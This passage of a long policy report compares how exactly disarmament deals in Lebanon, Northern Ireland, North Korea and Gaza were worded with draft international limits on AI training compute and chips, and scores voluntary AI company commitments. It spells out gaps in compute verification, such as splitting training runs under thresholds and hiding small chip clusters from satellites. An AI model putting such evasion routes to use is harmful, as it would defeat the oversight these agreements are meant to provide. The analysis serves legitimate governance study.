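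Israel has also added conditions that neither Lebanon nor Hezbollah can meet. Arab News' *Lebanon caught in crossfire of Hezbollah disarmament and Israeli occupation* reported that the defence minister, Israel Katz, ruled out withdrawal until Hezbollah had disarmed, Hamas had been dismantled and the threats from Syria had ended. Mohanad Hage Ali of the Carnegie research institute told the outlet that Lebanon's Shia community needed a timeline for withdrawal or a step-by-step framework, but had been offered neither.

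By early December the United States was preparing an international effort to support Lebanon's army and government, according to The Times of Israel's *US planning initiative to aid Lebanon’s recovery and strengthen state control*. The mandate of the UN force in southern Lebanon was due to expire on 31 December.

### Gaza: a clock that has not started

President Trump's plan for ending the war in Gaza, which he published on 29 September 2025, mixes exact promises with ones that leave details open. The UN Security Council annexed the plan to its *Resolution 2803 (2025)*.

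| | Hostages and prisoners | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Hostages within 72 hours of Israel's public acceptance | "Timeframes" for Israel's withdrawal, "linked to demilitarization", still to be agreed |
| What each side gives | All hostages, for 250 prisoners serving life and 1,700 detainees | Weapons "permanently beyond use" through "an agreed process" |
| Who checks | Nobody named | "Independent monitors", not named |

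Hamas released the last living hostages on 13 October 2025, three days after the ceasefire began. Returning the dead took much longer. By November 2026 all of the hostages had come back, but disarmament had not begun.

Comparing two promises within one agreement could help separate the effect of wording from the effect of the parties, and here the exact promise was kept better. But the two promises were very different. Hamas could return the hostages in a morning and receive prisoners in exchange, whereas giving up its weapons would leave it permanently exposed to Israel and rival armed groups.

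Security Council Resolution 2803 filled some of the gaps in November 2025. It authorized an International Stabilization Force under a Board of Peace headed by Trump, and the force's tasks include ensuring "the permanent decommissioning of weapons". The Israeli army, the force, the United States and the countries guaranteeing the deal were to agree on the timeframes. The Council set no date for that agreement and no fallback if they failed to reach it.

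#### The roadmap of July 2026

Mediators needed until 30 July 2026 to get Hamas's consent to a more detailed roadmap, whose full text is in WTOP News' *Read the full text of the deal for Hamas to disarm* (2026). A Palestinian committee of technocrats would take over the administration of Gaza, collect heavy weapons and store them. No weapons would go to Israel or any other non-Palestinian party. The committee would also license personal weapons under Palestinian law. An International Verification Committee, with members from the Board of Peace, the guarantors and the force, would certify each phase before the next could start.

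Disposal and agency are therefore fixed, at least for heavy weapons. Timing is open, but with a procedure for settling it that depends on several earlier steps:

1. All parties approve the roadmap.
2. Within 14 days of that approval, a timetable is ready, unless the verification committee allows longer.
3. The Palestinian committee enters Gaza.
4. The stabilization force deploys, and both sides complete their remaining ceasefire commitments.
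5. The process of giving up heavy weapons begins.

Four months later, at the end of November, Israel had still not approved the roadmap, so the 14-day period had not started. A deadline that starts only when every party consents does little to restrain a party that withholds consent. Colombia's government and the FARC had a similar dispute over D-Day, but both had signed the agreement, and they resolved the dispute within a week.

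The order of the later steps is also in dispute. Under the roadmap, disarmament is "linked to an Israeli withdrawal, in phases". KIRO 7's *A high-stakes test for Trump's Gaza ceasefire board as Hamas disarmament looms* reported that Nickolay Mladenov, the Board of Peace's representative for Gaza, wanted the two to move "in lockstep". But on 3 August the board announced that Israeli forces would withdraw past the Yellow Line, their October 2025 ceasefire position, only after Hamas had given up all its weapons and tunnels (Weiss, 2026, *Hamas must disarm before IDF withdrawal, Board of Peace says*).

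Hamas wanted a different order, with Israel acting first. Its negotiator Ghazi Hamad told Jaramillo, Diamond and Shalev (*Trump announces Gaza breakthrough*) that Hamas would take no step on weapons until Israel stopped its attacks, pulled back to the Yellow Line and let in more aid. The pullback would have required Israel to give up territory. *The Board of Peace's New Gaza Deal Faces Major Hurdles*, in The American Conservative, put Israel's share of Gaza at about 64%, compared with 53% at the line. An Israeli government spokesman told NBC News that the published version did not reflect Israel's positions.

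Reuters' *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026) reported that Israel's caretaker government approved a first deployment of the stabilization force on 29 November, but with a narrower mandate than the Security Council had given. Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* adds that Israel gave no start date and that it was unclear what the troops would do if Hamas refused to disarm. The Palestinian committee was still outside Gaza.

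### Which gaps did the parties manage to fill?

These are the grades for the signed texts:

| Text | Timing | Disposal | Agency | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taif 1989 | Fixed | Fixed | Open | Most militias disarmed, Hezbollah did not |
| Northern Ireland 1998 | Fixed, as an aim | Open | Fixed | IRA finished in 2005 |
| North Korea 2005 | Open | Absent | Open | Some plants disabled, then restarted |
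| Nuclear ban treaty 2017 | Open | Fixed (destruction) | Open | Date chosen, no nuclear-armed member |
| North Korea 2018 | Absent | Absent | Absent | No disarmament |
| Lebanon ceasefire 2024 | Open | Absent | Fixed | Partial disarmament in the south, then war |
| Gaza plan 2025 | Open | Open | Open | Not started |
| Gaza roadmap 2026 | Open | Fixed for heavy weapons | Fixed | Not started |

The grades alone predict little. The Gaza roadmap is more specific about disposal than the Good Friday Agreement, and the Taif deadline was as firm as any.

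Whether a detail can be settled after signature seems to depend more on which detail it is. The IRA and the commission settled a disposal method three years after the agreement, and the IAEA's members wrote inspection rules after the NPT was in force. Both tasks were largely technical, and in each case an existing body had the authority to carry them out. The nuclear ban treaty's members also set a deadline later without much trouble, though none of them had to meet it.

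The parties in North Korea, Lebanon and Gaza got stuck on who moves first and who certifies that a step is complete. The answers determine which side takes the risk. If Israel withdraws first, it may face an armed Hamas from a worse position, and if Hamas disarms first, Israel may never withdraw. If the agreement leaves the order open, the parties have to settle the hardest part of the bargain later, when they have less reason to compromise.

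Leaving details to a separate body also failed when that body was not in place. De Chastelain's commission was at work before the parties signed the Good Friday Agreement, but Lebanon and Israel were still choosing a verifier months after signing theirs. The Gaza negotiators named a committee to collect weapons, but it could not enter the territory.

### Would better wording have helped?

These agreements may instead have failed because someone never intended to disarm, in which case no wording would have saved them. This explanation fits Hezbollah best. The Taif Agreement had an exact deadline and other militias largely complied, but Hezbollah had a foreign protector and a reason to stay armed. Defining "militia" to include Hezbollah might have deprived it of an argument for keeping its weapons, but Syria would still have decided whether the clause applied.

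The explanation mostly holds for North Korea's weapons but holds less well for everything else. The more exact terms of 2007 were followed by real changes at Yongbyon, which the 2005 statement alone had not produced. But those changes required little of North Korea and could be reversed. It kept its bombs, and in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a uranium enrichment plant that had been missing from its declaration. A written verification plan in 2007 would not have changed North Korea's intentions, but it would probably have exposed them a year sooner, which would have been useful.

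The IRA is the main evidence against treating intentions as fixed. In April 1998 it publicly refused to disarm, as firmly as Hezbollah does now. An observer applying the rival explanation would have expected the agreement to fail, and been proved wrong by 2005. Keeping the weapons had become more politically damaging, and the agreement's wording helped by leaving the IRA a way to change its position until then.

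In Gaza, nobody can yet tell which details can be settled after signature. Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to* reports Mladenov saying that Hamas avoided serious talks on disarmament for months and that its July promise "still needs to be tested in reality". He also faulted Israel for only partly fulfilling its ceasefire commitments and said its continuing strikes delayed that test. In The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace urges Israel to advance Hamas disarmament framework*, Josh Gruenbaum, an adviser to the Board of Peace, said Israelis who wondered why Hamas's demilitarization had not begun "should ask their own government".

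Mladenov has also rejected the idea that the text is to blame. He told the Security Council that, a year after Resolution 2803, no party could credibly claim "that the obligations are unclear or that compliance cannot be measured". That is fair for the promises to stop fighting and to let the Palestinian committee in, but less convincing for the order of withdrawal and disarmament, which his own board described in two different ways within a week. Both sides may be unwilling to comply, but outsiders have trouble proving it as long as each side can cite a plausible reading in which the other must go first.

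### The case for signing anyway

Defenders of agreements that leave details open would argue that the alternative was often no agreement. The Gaza plan supports this view. Mediators needed almost ten months after the ceasefire to get Hamas to accept a disarmament roadmap, and Israel still had not accepted it four months later. If the mediators had insisted on settling disarmament before the ceasefire, the hostages might have stayed in captivity and the war might have continued at full intensity through 2026.

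Northern Ireland supports the same conclusion. If the negotiators had kept the wording about starting disarmament at once, Sinn Féin would have had to promise something the IRA refused to do 20 days later. The 2005 statement on North Korea also depended on vague wording, because "an appropriate time" was the only timing for the reactor that both sides could accept.

Negotiations can also collapse because one side asks for detail. In February 2019 Trump and Kim met in Hanoi to turn the Singapore statement into specific steps. Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex in exchange for relief from the heaviest UN sanctions. Trump wanted more of the nuclear programme included, and they left without signing anything. The demand for detail ended the talks, but it also showed that the two governments had never agreed on the substance.

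The parties' gains in the meantime therefore matter a great deal. An agreement that leaves details open is easy to defend if it stops a war or frees prisoners, even if disarmament never follows. The Singapore statement is harder to defend on those grounds, because North Korea had announced a pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests two months earlier, without any agreement, and it continued to produce material for bombs.

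Deferring a detail also changes the later bargaining over it. After Hamas returned the hostages, its weapons were its main remaining means of pressure, so it had more reason to keep them. Israel had less reason to hurry because it had recovered its hostages and still had troops in more than half of Gaza.

Mediators could try to get the benefits of both by leaving a number blank and naming someone to fill it in. For Gaza, the agreement might have named an arbiter who could impose a timetable if the parties had not agreed on one by a set date. Such a clause is no easier to sign than a fixed timetable if the parties already know how the arbiter is likely to rule. The parties in Aceh accepted binding rulings, but GAM was close to defeat and both sides wanted the war to end.

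## What would an agreement limiting AI chips and training have to specify?

The fullest public draft of an agreement to limit AI comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), not governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It starts from the view that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity if anyone built it with today's methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent its creation, perhaps for decades. The researchers accept that neither government is ready to sign. Even readers who doubt the danger can use the draft to see which details such an agreement would need.

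Developers train an AI system by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Each arithmetic operation is one FLOP, and the total measures the size of the training run. The largest runs need thousands of specialized chips, such as Nvidia's H100. Only a few companies can make these chips, and a building full of them is hard to hide, so they are AI's closest equivalent to a countable stock of missiles.

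| | In the text | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | No training above 10^24 FLOP, no further training of existing models above 10^23, approval needed above 10^22 | An exact definition of an AI chip |
| Timing | 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared site, a new register at least every 90 days, 14 days' notice of transfers | When the agreement enters into force |
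| Disposal | Destruction of discarded chips under supervision, with a certificate | How to destroy them |
| Agency | A technical body under a council of the United States and China | Many of the monitoring methods |

The MIRI team warns that the numbers in its draft "should still be treated only as guesses". It included them to make the draft concrete, and expects a real agreement to leave many of them to other documents, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left its inspection rules to later agreements with the IAEA.

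### Counting a training run

A training run of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) is large but not exceptional. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24, and by then developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit. The ban would therefore stop them from repeating work they had already done. Earlier arms control treaties have also set ceilings below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required navies to scrap dozens of large warships.

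Developers would need permission to train models using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would have to report each run in advance, open their code and data to inspection, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

These limits are exact only if the agreement also specifies how to count operations. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer might argue that an 8-bit operation is only half an operation. Under the draft, inspectors would count either the operations the chips performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

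But the definitions contain no rule for adding successive runs together. Suppose a company trains an existing model further in 100 runs, each just under 10^22 FLOP. No single run needs approval, yet the total is almost 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the limit on further training. The company would say it had obeyed every limit, even though an inspector would call this evasion.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which also argues against building superintelligence, proposes a stricter way to count training compute. A model's total includes its original training, any later training, the preparation of its data, and the training of any larger model whose output it learned from. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^23 FLOP training a new model on text from an older one that took 5 × 10^24. Under MIRI's definitions, only the 9 × 10^23 counts, so inspectors could approve the new model. Under Aguirre's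 method, its total is at least 5.9 × 10^24, far above the ban threshold.

Negotiators could not simply add this method to MIRI's limits. The older model in the example is already above 10^24, so its owner could not train it further, and the separate allowance of 10^23 would be useless. Aguirre also leaves out trial models that people have examined and discarded, and stops tracing backwards wherever a person made a "significant change" to the input. Two governments that distrust each other could honestly disagree about what is significant.

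### Why sixteen chips?

People could evade the limit on training by using chips that nobody supervised, so MIRI's draft requires owners to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would own that many.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Sixteen of them can perform 1.58 × 10^16, which gives:

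- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = about 632,000 seconds, or just over a week
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = about 63 million seconds, or two years

This assumes that the chips run at their full rated speed. Scher and colleagues get the same result by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and chips running at half their capacity, assumptions they call realistic but optimistic. The owner of a small cluster could train small models freely, but would have to run it continuously for two years to reach the banned amount of training.

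An owner might try to get around the limit by splitting a large cluster into groups of 16. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work on the same task. It also bans research into training methods that would let scattered chips do the work of one large site.

Larger clusters reach the limits much faster, which is why finding them matters more:

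| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When MIRI expects authorities to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

### A deadline that its own drafters expect countries to miss

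The last column of that table conflicts with the draft, which requires every country to locate and consolidate all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days. An appendix, however, allows two years to find clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. If MIRI's forecast is right, even countries that did their best would be in breach for about 20 months.

Ethiopia's 30-day deadline for disarming the TPLF had a similar flaw, though the consequences would be milder in an AI agreement. Most AI chips are in a small number of very large sites, which authorities could find within days. Finding the rest would take much longer, and that delay is dangerous because a hidden cluster of 100 chips could complete six training runs of 10^24 FLOP each in two years. As long as every country is missing the deadline, nobody can tell from a missed deadline which countries are cheating.

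MIRI's commentary suggests an alternative in which countries would declare sites in stages: those above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. MIRI worries that stages would give states more time to hide chips. But stages would let other governments distinguish a state that misses the ten-day deadline for its largest sites, which would be hard to excuse, from one that overlooks a university's 20 chips on day 120 but may just be slow.

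The 120 days run from the agreement's entry into force, but none of the fifteen articles specifies when that happens. Colombia's government and the FARC argued for a week over the same omission. A real treaty would almost certainly specify which countries must approve it before it takes effect, and the choice matters. Requiring only American and Chinese approval could let the 120 days begin before other countries with large data centres had joined, while requiring dozens of approvals would give owners months of warning in which to move chips.

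### Who could change the numbers, and who could block an inspection

A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate monitoring and maintain the list of approved training methods. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change the training limits, the size of a supervised cluster or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

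The technical body could therefore act quickly, which suits a fast-moving technology. But if the two governments disagreed, the old number would apply again after a month, even if it was outdated.

The vetoes cause more trouble when one government suspects the other of cheating. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected secret site, needs the consent of both council members, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The council also decides by consensus whether a country has broken the agreement, so neither could officially be found in breach without its own agreement. Monitors in Aceh had more authority over GAM and the Indonesian government than this body would have over China and the United States.

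The draft partly makes up for this. Each of the two governments would keep its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned, unfiltered. The draft would also let any member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project take "protective actions" on its own, from cyberattacks to air strikes, even against a data centre it had no right to inspect. The member would have to try milder measures first if time allowed, and the council would review the action only afterwards.

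Scher and colleagues regard force as a last resort and want the threat to be explicit because they think it will deter cheating. They are probably right that neither power would join without strong control over decisions. Negotiators could keep the vetoes on changes to the limits but drop them for inspections. The draft already protects governments from harassment by capping inspections at 20 a year in each country and letting the host approve the inspectors.

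### Destroying chips and deleting models

The draft would let owners keep most chips at declared sites and use them to run existing AI systems. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor the chips for banned training, and owners would have to switch the chips off where this monitoring was inadequate. This is closer to Nepal's storage of weapons in guarded containers than to the destruction of missiles under the INF Treaty.

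Destruction applies mainly to broken and surplus chips. These count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. A country that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and either surrender its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable.

The annex on methods of destruction does not exist yet. Its drafters could specify the result, such as that no one can repair the chip or reuse its memory, and list a few acceptable techniques. The plutonium agreement shows the risk of prescribing a single method, but that risk is smaller for chips because destroying them takes a shredder rather than a new industrial plant.

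MIRI considered destroying all AI chips. A country that wanted to break out of the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its supply. It could break out much sooner if the chips were kept. MIRI decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing every useful service that runs on the chips. Keeping them depends on effective monitoring.

Model weights are a much harder disposal problem. They are a computer file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Inspectors who watched a crew cut up a missile launcher knew that the Soviet Union had one launcher fewer, but an inspector who watches a company delete a model knows only that one copy is gone. No inspection could prove that every copy had disappeared, because deletion leaves no scrap to count and there is no reliable total to compare a count with.

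Developers have already published the weights of many large models, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them. They would limit further training of these models to 10^23 FLOP to keep people from improving them much.

That leaves existing models in use, which is acceptable only if they are not dangerous in themselves. In August 2025 the MIRI team thought existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to superintelligence. That judgement may no longer hold if new generations of models are released before an agreement. If a published model could do serious harm, governments would have to supervise how people run AI as well as how they train it. MIRI's team expects this to require more invasive controls and is unsure how well they would work.

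### A limit that ages

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would become less restrictive over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A limit of 840 rifles, by comparison, means roughly the same thing ten years later. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, developers could obey the FLOP limit three years after signature and still build a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at signature, which is 27 times the limit (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

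The figure of three comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, which the MIRI draft cites. Their best estimate is that the training needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, but their range runs from five months to fourteen. Aguirre cites a gain of 2.5 times a year for image recognition. Small differences in the yearly rate add up quickly:

| Efficiency gain per year | What a 10^24 run matches after three years | Years until a 10^22 run matches 10^24 at signature |
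|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 6 × 10^24 | 7.8 |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5.0 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.8 |

The last column shows when the agreement would stop working as its drafters intended. By then, anyone with 16 H100s could, without permission, match in a week a training run that would have been at the ban's threshold when the agreement began. Depending on the estimate, that would take three to eight years, but MIRI wants the halt to last for decades.

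Progress can also come in jumps. The same study estimates that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for training 7.2-fold on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

MIRI proposes banning research that makes training more efficient. If the ban limited efficiency gains to a factor of 1.2 per year, the unsupervised 10^22 run would need about 25 years to catch up. But research is harder to monitor than chips. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track many of them. It concedes, however, that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed.

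The parties could instead lower the limit each year. If the computation needed to train a model of a given capability fell threefold each year, the limit would have to drop from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years to stop the same models. Sixteen H100s could reach that in 27 days. To restore the two-year margin, the parties would have to cut the largest cluster allowed without supervision from 16 chips to about 0.6, so owners would have to declare even a single H100. Faster chips would make this worse, since one may do the work of several H100s.

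The rule for changing the limit matters as much as the starting number. Under MIRI's draft, the limit stays where it is unless both governments agree to lower it, so a government that wants to train larger models benefits from delay. Negotiators could instead write a schedule of reductions that applies unless both governments vote to stop it. If research slowed down, such a schedule would ban harmless work, though both governments would then have a motive to suspend it.

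### Would it be better to limit capabilities?

Training compute is only an indirect measure of the risks governments worry about. Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* argues that the link between the two is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models have often outperformed larger ones, and developers can improve a finished model by letting it compute more while it answers. Scher and colleagues, who cite Hooker's paper in the MIRI draft, acknowledge part of this criticism. They note that their plan relies heavily on AI continuing to need enormous training runs, and that newer reasoning models may be an early sign that this is changing.

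A limit on capabilities would avoid some of these problems. For example, if an agreement banned any system that could design a biological weapon, a developer could not escape the ban by training more efficiently, and a huge but harmless model would be legal.

MIRI's team would prefer a limit on capabilities but does not think it is workable, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A developer can estimate the training FLOP in advance, so an inspector can refuse permission before training starts. A capability test is possible only after at least some training, when the weights may already exist and somebody may have copied them.

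Capabilities are also hard to define. Aguirre proposes five tiers of regulation that depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions with real consequences, "without significant human oversight". A company and an inspector could observe the same system and disagree about whether the oversight was significant. On the scale for comparing texts, these criteria are mentioned but open. The top tier adds numerical thresholds for computation. It covers systems that are strong in all three respects and also exceed 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use, and Aguirre would ban those outright.

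The MIRI draft has the same difficulty with its central term. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and no one could safely test whether a system meets that definition. So that the parties don't have to prove it, the draft presumes that any project that breaks the training limits without permission is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such presumption, so its members have to judge a laboratory by its purpose.

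The draft still uses capability tests. The technical body could test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, pause a training run if the model showed "worrisome" abilities, and use the results to propose new limits. But a passing result can become outdated without any further training, since somebody may discover a better way to prompt the model.

Combining the two kinds of limit therefore seems more practical than using either alone. Governments can use a FLOP threshold to decide who needs permission, because both sides can calculate FLOP beforehand, and use tests to decide whether the threshold is still low enough. Aguirre's cap on speed in use would cover a model that becomes more powerful because its owner runs it on far more chips, which MIRI's training limits miss.

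### Other drafts set the limit up to a thousand times higher

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips internationally. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use.) Only four of them limit training: the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues. The last column converts limits on computing speed into the equivalent number of H100s.

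| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Cluster size that triggers supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

These numbers are exact, but they differ by a factor of a thousand. If efficiency triples each year, that gap equals more than six years of progress.

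Much of the gap between MIRI's and Aguirre's proposals comes from their different aims. MIRI wants to stop development before AI can automate AI research. Aguirre's cap is meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he would manage less extreme systems through licensing and by making companies legally liable for harm. He concedes that a cap on compute would have to be quite low to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society.

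Aguirre and MIRI's team also differ on how to enforce a limit. Aguirre would build the controls into the chips, so that a large cluster stops working unless a remote authority keeps renewing its permission. This would need fewer inspectors and reveal less about a company's work. MIRI's team doubts that current chips could resist tampering by a government, and cites an estimate that secure designs would take two to five years to develop. It therefore relies on people on site until the technology is ready.

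Aguirre's plan is less specific about timing. He suggests that within about a year the United States require companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP, but he sets no date for the agreement with China or for the international agency that would enforce it and could raise or lower the cap.

### Which checks are technically feasible?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: supervising declared chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They think the technology for supervising declared chips is already good enough, because inspectors can always cut the power if other checks fail. One way to allow normal use is to restrict the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables can make a cluster nearly useless for training.

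New chips are also fairly easy to track because so few companies make them and their key parts. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of factories.

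The checks can fail to find hidden chips, especially at small sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One computer program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

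Electricity records are a poor way to find AI chips, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and refrigerated warehouses also draw power steadily day and night. Sales records are more useful. Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of the remainder, but perhaps a million chips would still be unaccounted for. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

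The paper concludes that outsiders can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide anything. If a government deliberately hides its chips, outsiders cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000. Intelligence agencies may do better than this, since the satellite result comes from a single open study. But detection may also be harder than the paper estimates, because it leaves out legal obstacles and the problem of how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

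MIRI's team broadly agrees that larger sites are easier to find. It thinks sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, is unsure about those with 1,000, and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. To find small sites, it relies on police powers, sales records and whistleblowers. These could work well against a private company whose government wants to find its chips, but they are much weaker when the government is hiding them, which is the case the United States and China would worry about most.

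A higher limit would be easier to verify. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 28 hours to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but more than three years to reach the 10^27 in Aguirre's proposal. A site with 100,000 would reach the higher limit in about four months. If negotiators lower the limit to stop less capable systems, inspectors must be able to find smaller hidden sites, and at 10^24 FLOP these are already far too small for satellites to see.

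## How specific are the AI commitments made so far, and have they been kept?

The limits in those drafts are still proposals. Companies and governments have mostly promised to test AI models, share information, admit outside evaluators and keep talking. Almost none of these promises requires anyone to give up a chip or a model, so they should be easier to keep than a promise to disarm.

The table uses the three grades from the scale for peace agreements and treaties, but replaces the disposal method with the promised act. Each grade applies to the text as its signatories first accepted it.

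| Commitment | Date | Act | Body that checks | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Open ("immediately") | Mostly open | Absent | Public evidence for 53% of items on average |
| Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | Fixed | Fixed, but contents open | Absent | 12 of 20 companies had published by late 2025 |
| Seoul, 2024: stop if risks are intolerable | Absent | Open | Absent | Cannot be judged |
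| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Open | Fixed, but trigger open | Anthropic itself | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's evaluator pledge, September 2026 | Absent | Open | Open | Largely carried out for one evaluator |
| OpenAI's evaluator pledge, September 2026 | Absent | Open | Open | Narrower pilots agreed |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Absent | Open | Open | Too early to judge |
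| US–China talks on AI | Fixed, with two versions | Open | Absent | Unclear |
| US–China incident channel | Absent | Open | Absent | Still being set up in November |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Fixed | Mostly fixed | Fixed | Fines possible only since August 2026 |

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their own models for flaws by attacking them, protect unreleased weights and report what their models could do. The three-page document did not name anyone to check whether the companies kept these promises.

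Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. A zero on an item means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so some may have done more than their scores suggest.

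Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 76%. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main source of the disagreements. They call 76% substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would agree about half the time.

Companies had committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, for example, but the text does not define either. The team gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other actions worked against the goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. This lenient scoring raises the scores of vague promises, which makes it hard to use the scores to test whether precise ones do better.

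The promise to watermark AI-made sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, but half of the 16 companies got the points automatically because they made no models of that kind.

The results for single items are more useful:

| Item | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
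| Test for every risk the White House listed | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies seem to have kept the promises that took little effort or brought them customers. How precisely a promise was worded does not explain the pattern well. A programme to detect insider threats is about as concrete as any item in the document, yet only Anthropic showed that it had one. The promise to report capabilities is loosely worded, yet all 16 companies kept it, probably because describing what a model can do also helps to sell it. Joining a forum took almost no effort, since membership of one government consortium was enough.

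Secrecy may account for some of the low scores, particularly on protecting weights. That commitment had the lowest average, 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and nobody met all three items.)

The wording cannot explain the differences between companies' scores either, because they all signed nearly the same text. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, some companies scored well for things they would have done anyway.

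### Seoul: a deadline for a document

Companies made a more specific promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories and reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework nine months after the deadline.

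The promise had no inspector, but it hardly needed one. Anyone could look at a company's website and see whether the document was there.

The rest of what the companies promised in Seoul is much harder to check. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below them. But governments let each company choose the thresholds that were supposed to restrain it. The parties in Northern Ireland also left open an important detail, how the IRA would disarm, but they gave an independent commission the job of approving the method.

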